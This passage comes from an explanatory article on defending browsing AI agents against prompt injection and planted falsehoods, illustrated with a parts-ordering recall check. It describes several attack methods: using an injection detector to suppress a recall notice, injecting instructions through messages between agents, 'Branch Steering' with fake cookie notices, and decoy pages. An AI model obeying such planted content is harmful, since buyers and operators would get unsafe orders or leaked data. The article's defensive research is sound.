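*Attack success rates on 1,024 tasks in* BrowseSafe++. *The last two columns split the adapted attacks by their goal.*

GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 were not among the targets and may resist the attacks better, but the gap between the last two columns should still worry the lift company. An attacker would rarely get Sonnet 5 to take an action the user hadn't asked for. But if the attacker gets it to conclude that "there is no recall", it will place the order because the buyer has already asked it to.

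When the detector BrowseSafe-Guard screened pages for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the attacker's success rate after eight attempts fell from 79% to 60%. The success rate after 64 attempts fell only from 94% to 84%. The detector also blocked some harmless pages, which reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 98% to 91%.

Blocking pages also gives attackers a new way to hide them. When BrowseSafe-Guard flags a page, the agent gets a message instead of the page. Someone who can only post reviews could therefore hide the recall notice by posting an obvious injection below it. In 14 of the 862 successful attacks on the protected agent, the attacker achieved their goal even though the detector had blocked the page, in some cases because that goal was to disrupt the task. Because the agent gets a message, it can at least tell the buyer that the page was blocked.

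Neither markers nor detectors help much with a plain falsehood, and they can't restore a notice that never arrived.

### Separating the plan from the page

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) doesn't rely on a model to recognise attacks. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper that builds on it, CaMeL divides the work between two models. A planning model sees the user's request but none of the fetched text, and writes a program for the whole task. A reading model extracts information from the fetched text but can't call tools. Ordinary software runs the program and labels each value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the software checks those labels against the operator's rules.

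For the recall check, the planning model might write a program like this:

```
page   = fetch(supplier's recall page)
status = reader(page, "Is this part under recall? yes / no / unclear")
if status == "no":
    order(part)
else:
    tell_buyer(status)
```

Suppose a fake review on the page contains an instruction to email the company's customer list to a stranger. The reading model may be fooled, but it has no email tool, and the program has no step that sends email. The model can only pass back a value for `status`, so the review can't add an action, however it is worded.

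Suppose the review claims that the recall covers only older parts. If the reading model accepts this claim, `status` becomes "no" and the program places the order. A decoy page that lists no recalls has the same result, and removing the banner from the real page may too. In each case the program runs exactly as the planning model wrote it, but the buyer gets a recalled part. If the site returns a 403, the outcome depends on the plan. This plan can report "unclear", which serves the same purpose as the FAILED status in the lookup experiments, but a plan that offered only "yes" and "no" might force a wrong answer.

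Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that, under CaMeL, untrusted data can affect which of the plan's existing branches the agent takes but can't create new ones. They tested CaMeL on a benchmark in which one agent delegates work to others. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when every agent used it.

The remaining weakness is in the messages between agents. In one demonstration, a coordinating agent collected job applicants' details from a database and asked a second agent to send a summary to a colleague. An instruction planted in the database ended up in that summary. The second agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so its planning model added a step that emailed the data to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues then sent instructions and data between agents separately, which reduced successful attacks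 to zero. The agents completed fewer tasks as a result, but the drop was modest for the strongest models.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) applied the same design to agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking. The planning model has to anticipate everything that might appear on the screen, so its plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four on AgentDojo. With this protection, the agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. A recall check that only fetches pages would need a much simpler plan and should lose less performance.

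Foerster and colleagues also describe an attack they call Branch Steering, which has the same effect as the false review. Most plans include a step for closing a cookie notice. The attacker makes an advertisement look like a cookie notice, so the reading model returns the advertisement's position and the agent, following its plan, clicks through to the attacker's site. The researchers tried checking the screenshot against the page's code and using a second model to confirm the result, but they expect any such check to give only probabilistic protection.

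The company could strengthen the recall check by writing a rule that uses CaMeL's labels. The ordering tool could require the recall status as an input, and the rule could reject any status that came only from the supplier. The protection would then come from a second source, and CaMeL would ensure that the agent used it.

### Independent sources

Checking a second source is the only one of these defences that can correct a false "no recall". Suppose again that 10% of parts are under recall, and that a dishonest supplier always hides the recall behind a decoy. A clean page from the supplier leaves the probability of a recall at 10%. If the regulator's register lists nine recalls out of ten, a clean result from the register lowers the probability to about 1%. But if the regulator copies the supplier's website and receives the same decoy, the probability stays at 10%.

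The tests by Wei and colleagues and by Zscaler support this indirectly, because agents that also had the true facts usually rejected the false ones. But the sources have to get their facts independently, since planting the same false number in several places fooled an agent in Wei's tests.

The operator should also choose the second source in advance. An agent that looks for one after reading the supplier's page might follow a link to another site the supplier controls, or find a page that somebody has pushed up the search results. A fixed address for the regulator's register avoids both problems. If the register doesn't load, perhaps because the government site refuses unverified fetchers, the agent should tell the buyer that the check is incomplete.

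### Asking a person before an irreversible action

Human confirmation works best when the person sees something the agent didn't. A message that reads "No recall found. Order the part?" gives the buyer only the agent's mistaken conclusion. A link to the supplier's recall page is more useful because the buyer's browser would fetch the version meant for people, without anyone having to disguise an agent as a human visitor. This would expose a decoy sent only to agents, but not a lie that the supplier shows to everyone.

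The user has to see the approval request before the agent acts. In *BrowseSafe++*, the protected agent still finished the user's task in 182 of the 194 successful attacks that changed files, messages or other data. A user who checked only whether the task was done would have missed nearly all of these attacks. A request to approve each payment or outgoing message would have shown the extra action.

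People would probably approve requests without reading them if they got too many, so it makes sense to save requests for actions that are hard to undo. The agent could reserve the brake part without asking if the reservation is free to cancel, then ask before paying or before anyone fits the part. The company can also enforce these approvals in its ordering system, as ARGUS does for required scans, so that the agent can't skip them when something else fails.

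The table sets these defences beside the narrower ones from earlier experiments.

| Defence | Content withheld | Content replaced | Content added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared failure status | Dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.9% (Sethi) | | |
| Requirement tied to the action | No protection lost in 576 runs (Ma) | | |
| Search tool that reports a miss | Abstention rose from 24% to 84% in three of seven agents (Chandradevan) | | |
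| Checks for unusable pages | Found 79% of unusable real pages (Zhang) | | |
| Signed agent identity | Indirect: a fetcher with a published address received 77% of refused pages (Chen and colleagues) | | |
| Second fetch as a browser | 61% of refusals disappeared (Chen and colleagues) | Found 97% of all planted changes, or 77% with one browser copy (Chen and colleagues) | Same test, only for text hidden from browsers |
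| Marking text as untrusted | | | Attack success as low as 1% with fixed attacks, above 95% with adapted ones (Nasr and colleagues) |
| Injection detector | | | Adapted attacks fell from 94% to 84% (*BrowseSafe++*) |
| Separating plan and data | | | Planted instructions fell from 12.9% to 0.2% (Peters-Gill and colleagues), but false content can still choose the branch (Foerster and colleagues) |
| Independent source | | | Twelve pages of false data failed against agents with the correct data (Wei) |
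| Human confirmation | | | |

*Blank cells mark combinations that none of these studies tested.*
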